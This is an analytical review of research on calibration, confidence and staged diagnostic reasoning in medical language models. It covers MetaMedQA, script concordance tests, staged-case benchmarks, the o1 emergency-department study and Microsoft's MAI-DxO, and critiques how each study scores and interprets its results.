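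Later researchers ran MetaMedQA on newer systems. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) covers GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol and Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to the options it receives and writes no text.

| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | AUROC | Chose "I don't know" when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.4% | 79.7% | 0.582 | 25.9% |
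| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 91.2% | 0.819 | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.801 | 8.6% |
| Jev | 74.8% | 81.1% | 0.845 | 10.5% |

GPT-5.5 also chose "None of the above" in 67.8% of the questions where it was correct, compared with 19.1% for GPT-4.1 nano.

GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence comes largely from the 162 unanswerable questions. It missed about 148 of them, which is 62% of its 237 errors, and got about 93% of the other questions right. It gave at least 90% confidence to 180 of its errors. Only about 89 errors were on the other questions, so at least about 91 of the high-confidence errors were on unanswerable ones.

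The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on these questions is surprisingly large, and the prompts may explain some of it. GPT-5.5 also had to state whether it needed more information, which could have made it more likely to treat the question as flawed. The scoring is also strict, because MetaMedQA counts "None of the above" as an error on a question about an invented organ, even though that answer rejects every false option.

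As with model B, small differences near the top of GPT-6 Sol's confidence scale help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A cut-off of 90% would be almost useless, since 93% of its answers exceed it and 14% of those are wrong. But with a higher cut-off that accepts only about half of its answers, 94% of the accepted ones are right. Software could use these small differences after testing on questions with known answers, but few readers would take 95% confidence as a warning that an answer may be wrong.

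Jev was better calibrated, but GPT-6 Sol was at least as accurate when both systems answered about half the questions.

### Nazzal's test and the two meanings of metacognition

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) disputes the conclusion that models lack metacognition. He invented 45 cases in which a patient's memory problems come from either an Alzheimer-type illness or depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis, and some had conflicting or missing information. GPT-4.1 nano gave a diagnosis and a confidence figure for each case under three versions of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials.

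The model's confidence was higher when the evidence was stronger and about 5 points lower when information was missing. After adjustment for the strength of the evidence, its confidence was about 5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.876. Conflicting information did not significantly lower its confidence. In cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and some signs of depression, the model was right in 4 of 9 trials but averaged 73% confidence.

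These results rest on little data. The evidence favoured neither diagnosis in 27 of the trials, so only 108 had a right answer, and the model got 101 of those right. The AUROC therefore depends on seven errors, all in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's. The nine trials in the weak spot came from only three cases.

The two conclusions rest partly on different definitions of metacognition. Suppose a model is given the case of the woman with the amputated leg and must choose between a clot, a torn muscle, an infection, a cyst and "None of the above". It chooses the clot with 60% confidence, but would have 95% confidence in that answer for a patient with both legs. The model fails by MetaMedQA's standard because it did not notice that all four diagnoses were wrong, but it shows some metacognition by Nazzal's standard because its confidence fell when the evidence changed.

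Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement. GPT-4.1 nano took both tests, and its AUROC, the measure Nazzal prefers, was 0.876 on Nazzal's cases but a poor 0.582 on MetaMedQA. Nazzal's cases all involve one choice between two diagnoses, and most were easy. MetaMedQA covers many subjects and includes questions that have no answer, on which a confident choice lowers the AUROC. Nazzal's results show that a model's confidence can follow the evidence on a familiar choice, but not that a doctor could rely on it across medicine.

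### When the answer or the information is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues ran two tests of how five models respond to uncertainty. In one, they added warnings that the information might be incomplete, and in the other, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They conclude that the models' confidence changes little when clinical information is lost.

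However, neither change removed any clinical information. Adding the warnings changed neither the questions nor the models' accuracy. GPT-5 was right 82% to 84% of the time and gave about 80% confidence throughout, so it was well calibrated, and lower confidence would have made its calibration worse. But GPT-4o and the smaller models were overconfident with and without a warning.

The test with the missing option has a similar problem. If a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and vitamin C is not on the list, the question gives enough information, but the list is faulty. A model that detects this could reasonably avoid choosing "insufficient information".

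GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" in only 19% of these questions, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, so it did worse by that measure. But its average confidence fell more, from 81% to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 86%. About 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers had high confidence (above 80%), compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o would be better for a user who saw only the answers, but GPT-5 would be safer for one who also saw the confidence figures and ignored answers below 80%.

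Letting a model abstain helps only if it abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), Jev declined to answer about 4.5% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose by at most half a percentage point. If a model with 75% accuracy declined the same share of questions, and would have gotten all of them wrong, its accuracy on the rest would rise by about 3.5 points.

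In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 medical conversations, then collected replies from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information, ask about it or qualify its advice.

In a sample of 50 replies, AI judges rated 24% as too definite, while two independent clinicians rated 30% and 48% as too definite. All four AI judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, so studies that rely on such judges may underestimate how often models answer too confidently.

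The deletions were crude. Of the 33 shortened messages in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. When Afrasyab kept only the replies to clinical questions that really lacked information, the clinicians' figures rose slightly, to 32% and 54%. Models may do worse in practice, because a patient who forgets to mention a drug leaves no clue as obvious as a message that stops mid-word.

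### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

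One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from guessing, so it should abstain.

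The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but not that it caused the models' behaviour. Training experiments provide better evidence. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems, and the effect may differ in medicine.

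*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that detect a missing premise in their intermediate reasoning but fill the gap with an assumption and give a definite answer anyway. Training them to judge whether a question is answerable before solving it raised abstention to nearly 100% in cases where they had detected the gap. The tests included medical diagnosis questions. This suggests that some failures to abstain come from what a model does after it detects missing information.

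Grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain and why it doesn't hedge, since a hedged answer may lose marks, but not why GPT-6 Sol would state 97% confidence in a guess. Most tests ignore stated confidence, so a model could guess and state 20% without losing marks.

### Training on human preferences

Training on human preferences could also explain the high figures. After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further on people's judgements of which replies are better. If people prefer confident replies, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this as a source of overconfidence but does not measure it.

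Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI result about GPT-4. The probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs, but less well afterwards.

In theory, a model should be well calibrated at the earlier stage. Training on text penalises a model more when it assigned a lower probability to the words that actually came next. If it consistently assigned too much probability to the statements it rated most likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the excess.

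The GPT-4 result indicates that later training can damage calibration, but it does not show that human preferences were the cause, because reinforcement learning can also reward correct answers. The result is also about word probabilities, which can differ greatly from the confidence a model states. In the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, a small Llama model stated 97% confidence on average when the right option was missing, while its word probabilities implied 28%, barely above the 25% of a random guess among four options.

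The evidence that preference training causes overconfidence is weaker than the evidence that grading does. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on preferences from people who favour assured replies and one on preferences that ignore tone, and compare their stated confidence. Both causes could affect whether a model expresses doubt about a familiar diagnosis, but neither explains why it gives that diagnosis over others.

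### Are newer models better calibrated?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are better calibrated. GPT-5 was much better calibrated than GPT-4o on the Indian exam questions, GPT-5.5 was far better calibrated than the small GPT-4.1 nano on MetaMedQA, and newer models were less overconfident on mARC-QA. But GPT-6 Sol's confidence on MetaMedQA exceeded its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 6 points for the older GPT-5.5, though the prompts differed.

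Some of the improvement may come from accuracy alone. A model that always states 95% confidence is overconfident by 35 points when it gets 60% of answers right and by 5 points when it gets 90% right, even though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. Discrimination is therefore the better test of progress. In the MetaMedQA results, it rose from 0.582 for GPT-4.1 nano to about 0.8 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, roughly the level of model C.

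GPT-6 Sol's confidence figures were more useful on a set of difficult published cases in which the four options always included the right diagnosis. The model gave at least 90% confidence to 71% of its answers, and 91% of those were right. About a third of its errors had confidence that high, compared with three-quarters on MetaMedQA.

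## Tests that reveal a case in stages

The writer of a complete vignette has already picked out the facts that matter, so a model only has to interpret them. A woman who sees her doctor about calf pain may not mention a recent flight or her hormone treatment unless asked. The doctor has to think of a clot early enough to ask about them, also consider a muscle injury and an infection, and revise the likelihood of each as she answers. The "seek more information" option in mARC-QA tests whether a model detects that information is missing, but not whether it can choose what to ask.

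Staged tests release a case in parts. Some measure how much a model's answer changes with each new fact, and others require the model to request the facts.

### How script concordance testing works

Medical schools tested how people revise an opinion long before language models existed. In a script concordance test, the test taker reads a short, uncertain case, a hypothesis and one new finding, then judges how the finding changes the hypothesis. A "script" is the network of knowledge about an illness that a clinician recalls when seeing a patient. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write and score the items.

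An invented item about the woman with calf pain, who in this version has both legs, could look like this:

- Hypothesis: she has a blood clot in her left calf.
- New finding: an ultrasound scan of the whole leg shows no clot.
- Rating: the clot becomes much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2).

A panel of 10 to 20 experienced doctors takes the test first, and their answers serve as the answer key. The credit for a rating is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular rating. In an example from Fournier and colleagues, 15 members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. A candidate who answers −2 earns 15/15 = 1, one who answers −1 earns 2/15 = 0.13, and one who answers 0 earns 1/15 = 0.07. The other two ratings earn nothing.

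Candidates therefore have to judge the strength of a finding's effect as well as its direction. For example, if the new finding is only that both calves measure the same, eight panel members might choose −1, seven 0 and three −2. A candidate who answers −2 agrees with most of the panel about the direction but scores only 0.38, while one who answers 0, meaning no change, scores 0.88.

Most doctors would also fall short of a perfect score. A randomly chosen member of that panel would have an expected credit of about 0.85 on either item, so a model's score should be compared with a figure like that rather than with 100%.

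### The models' scores and their extreme ratings

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Liam McCoy (not the McCoy of the cipher experiments) and others gave language models 750 script concordance questions from ten collections in several countries and specialties. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested four models, and GPT-4o ranked first among them.

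The published version covers ten. According to the PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The reasoning models matched or outperformed students on several of the collections, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

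The models chose the extreme ratings, −2 and +2, too often, and often changed their opinion in response to findings the panel considered irrelevant. This is overconfidence about how much one fact should count, which differs from giving a high confidence figure for a wrong answer. For example, a model might rule out a clot because the two calves are the same size.

PcMED Project reports that the reasoning models were especially prone to extreme ratings, and suggests that training a model to reason step by step may make it less flexible. The scores are mixed evidence for this, since three reasoning models scored below GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, but the highest score went to o3, a reasoning model.

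The labels on the scale could also cause some of the extreme ratings. For diagnosis, Fournier and colleagues suggest labels that mix a change in likelihood with a final level of likelihood, since +1 is "more likely" but +2 is "very likely". If a clot was already very likely and the new finding is irrelevant, a literal reader could pick +2 because the clot is still very likely, while the panel picks 0. The guidelines recommend an introduction and practice items for human candidates, who find the format unfamiliar. Anyone testing a model could reword the labels to see whether its ratings change.

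### Is disagreement with the panel an error?

A panel's votes are opinions about the patient, and they can be wrong. Suppose that 30% of patients with a clot have calves of equal size, compared with 80% of similar patients without one. If the odds of a clot were two to one beforehand, equal calves would lower them to three to four (2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.75). The change is substantial, so the seven panel members who chose 0 (no change) were mistaken, yet a model that gave the same answer would score 0.88.

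Fournier and colleagues keep questions that divide the panel, because these distinguish experienced from inexperienced candidates better than unanimous ones do. The main argument for the method is that if agreement with the panel rises with experience, the panel's judgement presumably contains something that doctors learn from patients. But doctors also learn shared habits, and the rise could come from either. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to score the test is still debated. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* adds that teachers struggle to give candidates clear and helpful feedback.

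A single disagreement with the panel is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, but a consistent tendency across 750 questions is stronger, especially if it also appears on questions where nearly all the panel agreed. Separate scores for those questions would help show whether it does.

### Revisions compared with what happened to the patient

Another solution is to replace the panel with the patient's outcome. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used the intensive-care records of 2,000 patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its previous estimate added.

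For the main model, Qwen3-8B, seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error also rose in the seven other models. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and raised the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, which raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points.

A model can reasonably give some weight to an earlier estimate, since the estimate may reflect data that the model can no longer see. In this test the researchers had made the estimate up, and the model had no way of knowing that. The larger problem is that Qwen3-8B could hardly do the task. Without the earlier estimate, its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. All eight models were small open ones, so the results show how weak models revise poor guesses and provide little evidence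 about the strongest models.

When Zeng and Zhang added a neutral finding, Qwen3-8B's estimate did not change, which differs from what Liam McCoy's team found. Neutral findings in a script concordance test are probably harder to recognise, because the test's writers choose them to look relevant.

### Real emergency notes

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses script concordance questions based on notes from an American emergency department. For each of 194 cases, an emergency physician listed three to five possible diagnoses and released the evidence in steps. At each step, eight models rated how the new evidence affected a diagnosis and then ranked the whole list. Two physicians also rated the evidence independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

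The two physicians gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings were closer, with a correlation of 0.766, where 1 would mean identical order. The models' final rankings had correlations with the agreed ranking of between 0.443 (Phi-4, a small model) and 0.634 (GPT-5.2). So the models agreed with the physicians less than the physicians agreed with each other, though the comparison is not exact because the models were compared with the agreed ranking and the physicians only with each other.

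Reasoning did not help. GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses significantly worse with it. Claude also gave 737 nonzero ratings with reasoning and 418 without, while GPT-5.2 gave 323 with reasoning and 354 without. The tendency to react to every finding therefore seems to depend on the model and its settings.

Mehandru and colleagues found that accuracy fell as evidence accumulated within a case, and suggest that early ranking errors carried forward. Their control makes this doubtful. When they gave each model all the evidence at once and asked it to pick the diagnosis, there was no early ranking to carry forward, yet seven of the eight models did worse than in stages. GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 61.9% right with all the evidence at once and 70.1% in stages. The two tasks had different instructions, which may explain some of the difference,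 but there is no sign in these results that staging itself lowered accuracy.

When the team added the physician's explanation of each step, the same model's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 85.6%. Mehandru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models lack structured reasoning more than knowledge. But in one of the explanations they print, the physician states which diagnosis is least likely, so part of the gain could come from the model copying that hint.

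The models did much worse when they had to name the final diagnosis from the notes without a list to choose from. The best model, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, matched the recorded billing code for 39.9% of patients and the broader disease category for 45.1%. A model can give the right diagnosis but the wrong code, because several codes can describe one illness. There is no physician score on this task for comparison.

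### Twenty-one models and an all-or-nothing score

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested whether models can keep several diagnoses open. They took 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and revealed each one in stages to 21 models. As each case unfolded, the models answered questions about the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Many questions had several right options, and the model had to select all of them.

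HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models failed more than 80% of the questions on the differential diagnosis but fewer than 40% of those on the final diagnosis. The paper itself states only that failure rates for the differential diagnosis "often" exceeded 80%.

Much of that 80% failure rate comes from the scoring. A model failed a question if it missed any right option or included any wrong one. A doctor who named only four of five reasonable diagnoses would also fail. Suppose a question lists eight possible diagnoses, and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It would get all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸) and fail the other 83%.

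The paper's other figures show that the models were often partly right. Its summary score, PrIME-LLM, is the area of a five-sided shape that plots a model's accuracy on five types of question, scaled so that 1 is perfect. This equals the average of the products of neighbouring accuracies. A model that got 20% on the differential diagnosis and 100% on everything else would score (0.2 + 0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires at least 45% on the differential diagnosis even with perfect marks elsewhere. The accuracy figures behind the score must therefore include credit for partly right answers.

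With that credit, the gap is smaller but remains. In Rao and colleagues' regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for the differential diagnosis than for the final one. Some of that gap is expected, because the model has seen much more of the case by the time it names a final diagnosis.

The models' settings also affect the result. Rao and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever a model offered the choice, to test the base models. This probably lowered the scores of newer systems such as Claude 4.5 Opus, and a doctor who uses such a model with reasoning on might see fewer failures. But the setting can't account for the whole result, because OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reason before every answer, and Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that all 21 models failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

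The paper compares "reasoning" models with the rest (0.76 against 0.67 on the summary score), but it counts Claude 4.5 Opus as a reasoning model despite the setting. The comparison is mostly between newer and older systems, and it doesn't show how much switching reasoning on would help.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep their uncertainty, but the failure rates don't establish either claim. A model would fail whether it listed too many diagnoses or too few, and the study was not designed to compare models with clinicians. The cases are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

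The models also received the next batch of information even when they had failed at the differential diagnosis, whereas a doctor on a ward who has not thought of a clot may never order the scan that would show it.

### Cases in which the model must ask

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) made the models order the tests. A haematologist wrote 20 difficult new cases of blood cancer and related diseases, most of them relapsed or resistant to treatment. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward, and the final work-up, when the genetic results come in. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time until it chose to commit to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

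Of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score (68.1%) and Llama 3.3 70B the lowest (40.2%). Even with credit for partly right answers, every model did worst on the list of alternative diagnoses. The models averaged 43.6% on that list, compared with 66.6% on the main diagnosis. This 23-point gap is close to the one in Rao and colleagues' regression, which used entirely different cases, so the weakness is more likely to be real. Braitsch and colleagues warn that alternatives are harder to score than the main diagnosis because experts disagree about which ones belong on the list.

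The models asked for less and less as the cases went on:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnosis fully right | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly right | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

About 59% of all requests produced a result. If that rate was similar in each round, a typical model obtained about one of the roughly four results available in the last round. The results it missed included gene panels, chromosome studies and evidence of how the cancer had responded to treatment. Doctors use these results to choose treatment in such cases, and the answer key for the last round often required them.

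Several models requested only one or two items in the last round before giving a final answer. Two sometimes requested nothing, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale in apparently five of the 20 cases and Qwen3 235B in apparently three.

Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as a failure to seek information, and note that models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). A stronger model may make both better requests and better use of the results, so the correlation doesn't show that requesting more would have raised a given model's score. The test may also have discouraged some requests. About 15% of all requests were for results not yet available in that round. A model that requested a gene panel in the first round and didn't get it may not have requested it again in the third.

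### Did the models cling to their first diagnosis?

Of the first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the last round. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, but Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14.

Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring, but often the models had not stuck to an early diagnosis. In one case, many models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder in the first round and correctly changed this to acute leukaemia in the last. They lost marks for leaving out the exact subtype and risk group, and the trajectory analysis counted them as having got worse. It counted 26 of the 29 models that began the case with a right diagnosis this way. A doctor still needs the subtype to choose a treatment, but a model that correctly updates its diagnosis without naming the subtype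 has not fixated in the way that MedEinst tests for.

The models' written reasoning gave little warning of these failures. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reasoning of 17 models, including its own, and found that 91% of the entries met a published standard for good clinical reasoning and only 8.8% contained errors. The grading rules explain much of the contrast between these high grades and the wrong diagnoses. The grader judged each explanation by the information the model had at the time, and it did not count incomplete work-ups as errors because other parts of the test covered them. An argument for the wrong subtype could therefore pass as sound even though the model had never asked for the gene panel. A doctor who reads only the reasoning could miss the problem for the same reason, so it is safer to check which tests the model has not mentioned.

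The paper says that the models fail as inexperienced doctors do, but it bases this only on error labels borrowed from research on doctors. No clinicians worked through the 20 cases, so nobody knows whether 68% would be a poor score for a haematologist on such hard cases.

### What a model loses by stopping early

A model that commits to a wrong diagnosis early might have been wrong even with more evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested this using cases with a marked point at which the evidence becomes sufficient for a diagnosis. When a model committed to a wrong diagnosis before that point, the researchers showed it the remaining evidence up to that point. It then ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model.

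Many of the early errors were therefore avoidable, because the models could use the evidence once they had it. However, the models did not see their earlier diagnoses. A model that did might be less likely to change its answer, as Qwen3-8B was when it saw its earlier risk estimate.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found a similar pattern in psychiatry, where models' diagnoses were less accurate when made too early than when made on time. Models also did worse when the information arrived in sequence than when they had all of it from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate with full information, but its accuracy fell the most when the information came in sequence, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 declined less. A prompt that allowed the models to abstain helped only a little.

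Models can ask more questions when their instructions encourage it. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that prompts models to seek context and express doubt. BODHI increased how often one model asked a suitable clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another from zero to about 74%. Developers can also build a system around ordering tests step by step, as Microsoft did with MAI-DxO.

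A model can waste time and money by asking for too much. A doctor who suspects a clot in a calf can order one scan and act on it, without first requesting a gene panel. OncoRounds, the test that Braitsch and colleagues built, stops a run after too many invalid requests but doesn't penalize valid requests that add nothing. A model could therefore raise the share of information it obtains by asking for everything available, including tests a good doctor wouldn't order.

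## Scores of models and doctors on difficult cases

OpenAI's o1 did much worse than physicians on mARC-QA, but when given the records of real emergency patients, it listed the right diagnosis more often than two attending physicians did. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports the emergency result and five experiments on written cases that used an early version of o1 called o1-preview.

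### Published diagnostic puzzles

The team first gave o1-preview 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series that researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. For each case, the model wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. On 70 of the cases, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4 in an earlier study.

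Some of these cases may have been in the model's training text. The model scored 73.5% (25 of 34) on cases published after that text ended and 79.8% on earlier ones. The difference could be chance, but 34 cases are too few to rule out some help from memory.

The scoring gave full marks if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), includes among its successes a patient infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*, for whom the model listed anthrax of the skin as the most likely diagnosis and the right infection third. A doctor who read the whole list could have found this useful, but one who took only the first answer would have made the wrong diagnosis. The 21-model staged study used much stricter, all-or-nothing scoring.

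In another experiment, physicians graded how reasoning was presented in written answers to 20 teaching cases. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, and attending physicians on 28 of 80. However, the blood cancer cases showed that a model can argue well for a wrong diagnosis.

### The 89% against 34% management result

The most widely quoted figures come from five cases with questions about what to do next for the patient. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians with their usual resources, such as internet search. GPT-4 scored 42% alone, and physicians who could consult it scored 41%. The physicians and GPT-4 had answered the same five cases in an earlier study, for which 25 experts helped draw up the marking scheme.

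allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that this scheme rewards long lists. One of its questions asks how to investigate unintended weight loss. The scheme offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for a needless or wrong test. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford enough food.

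Suppose a doctor suggests seven tests, each worth a point, and a model suggests 34, of which 17 earn a point. The doctor scores 7/19 (37%) and the model 17/19 (89%), even though all of the doctor's suggestions were useful and only half of the model's were. The model's other 17 tests would not lower its score, though they could cost the patient money, take time and possibly involve a biopsy.

The objection also applies to the part of the first experiment where o1-preview suggested tests. For a patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy if leukaemia was suspected. The graders rated this plan "helpful", one step below full marks.

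Length is unlikely to explain the whole 55-point gap, because GPT-4 also tends to write long answers and got only 42% under the same scheme. At least one question, on antibiotics, gives no points for clinically wrong choices, as allenlimd acknowledges. Different graders marked the older answers, so some of the gap could also come from a change in strictness. Regrading all the answers together, with a deduction for unnecessary tests, would show how much of the lead remains.

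allenlimd goes further and argues that the model's advantage is small or absent wherever a test measures focused judgement. One example is a set of six diagnostic cases that have never been public, on which o1-preview's median was 97% and that of physicians with their usual resources was 74%. The estimated difference was 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 41. That result is uncertain because there were only six cases, but it is not evidence of a small advantage.

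Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, discussed it with Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* a few weeks after the objection appeared, but the interview does not cover the marking scheme. Rodman describes the study as validating the models' diagnostic performance and says its basic claim is that this performance holds with real clinical data. That claim depends on the emergency patients, so it would stand even if the 89% were far too high.

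### Seventy-six emergency patients

For the emergency experiment, the team randomly chose 76 patients who had been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same text from each patient's record at three points. Each listed up to five diagnoses, a limit that removes most of the advantage of a long list.

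These are the shares of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one:

| | Arrival (triage) | After the emergency doctor's assessment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for nine more patients than the first physician and 13 more than the second. By admission, its lead over the first physician had shrunk to two patients.

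Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. To hide the source, software reduced every answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out abbreviations. The graders also tried to guess the source. One answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of the lists. The other answered "can't tell" for 83.6% and guessed correctly for 15.2%. If these are shares of all the lists, that grader was nearly always right when guessing. The disguise was therefore imperfect but probably good enough, because bias on about a sixth of one grader's lists could hardly explain the whole lead at triage.

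allenlimd concludes from the shrinking lead that the model's advantage fades as information accumulates. There is another explanation. According to the preprint's methods, the later records included the treating doctor's own assessment, and at admission the plan for the patient as well. Everyone could therefore read what a colleague suspected, which would bring the lists closer together. It also means that the 81.6% at admission is partly the treating doctor's work. The triage result depends less on this, although the nurse's record there included a presumptive diagnosis.

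The two physicians worked only from text, without seeing or questioning the patient. The experiment is good evidence that o1 could offer a useful second opinion on a written record, at least in one hospital and for patients ill enough to be admitted.

### How MAI-DxO questions a patient and orders tests

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to choose what to ask and which tests to run, whereas in the emergency experiment other people had already made those choices. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced MAI-DxO's results in October, on the day the study appeared in *Science*. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the method.

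Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The person or system being tested can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a matching question or order. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case, because answering "not available" would reveal that the real doctors had not needed that test. Another model scores the diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same.

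MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the work for consistency. The system then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis, and starts another round if there is more to find out.

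DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a column about the published study, retells one of its examples. A patient had repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation with several causes. With MAI-DxO's instructions, the system connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with earlier stomach bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

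The scores on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with the estimated cost of the visits and tests, were:

| | Right diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

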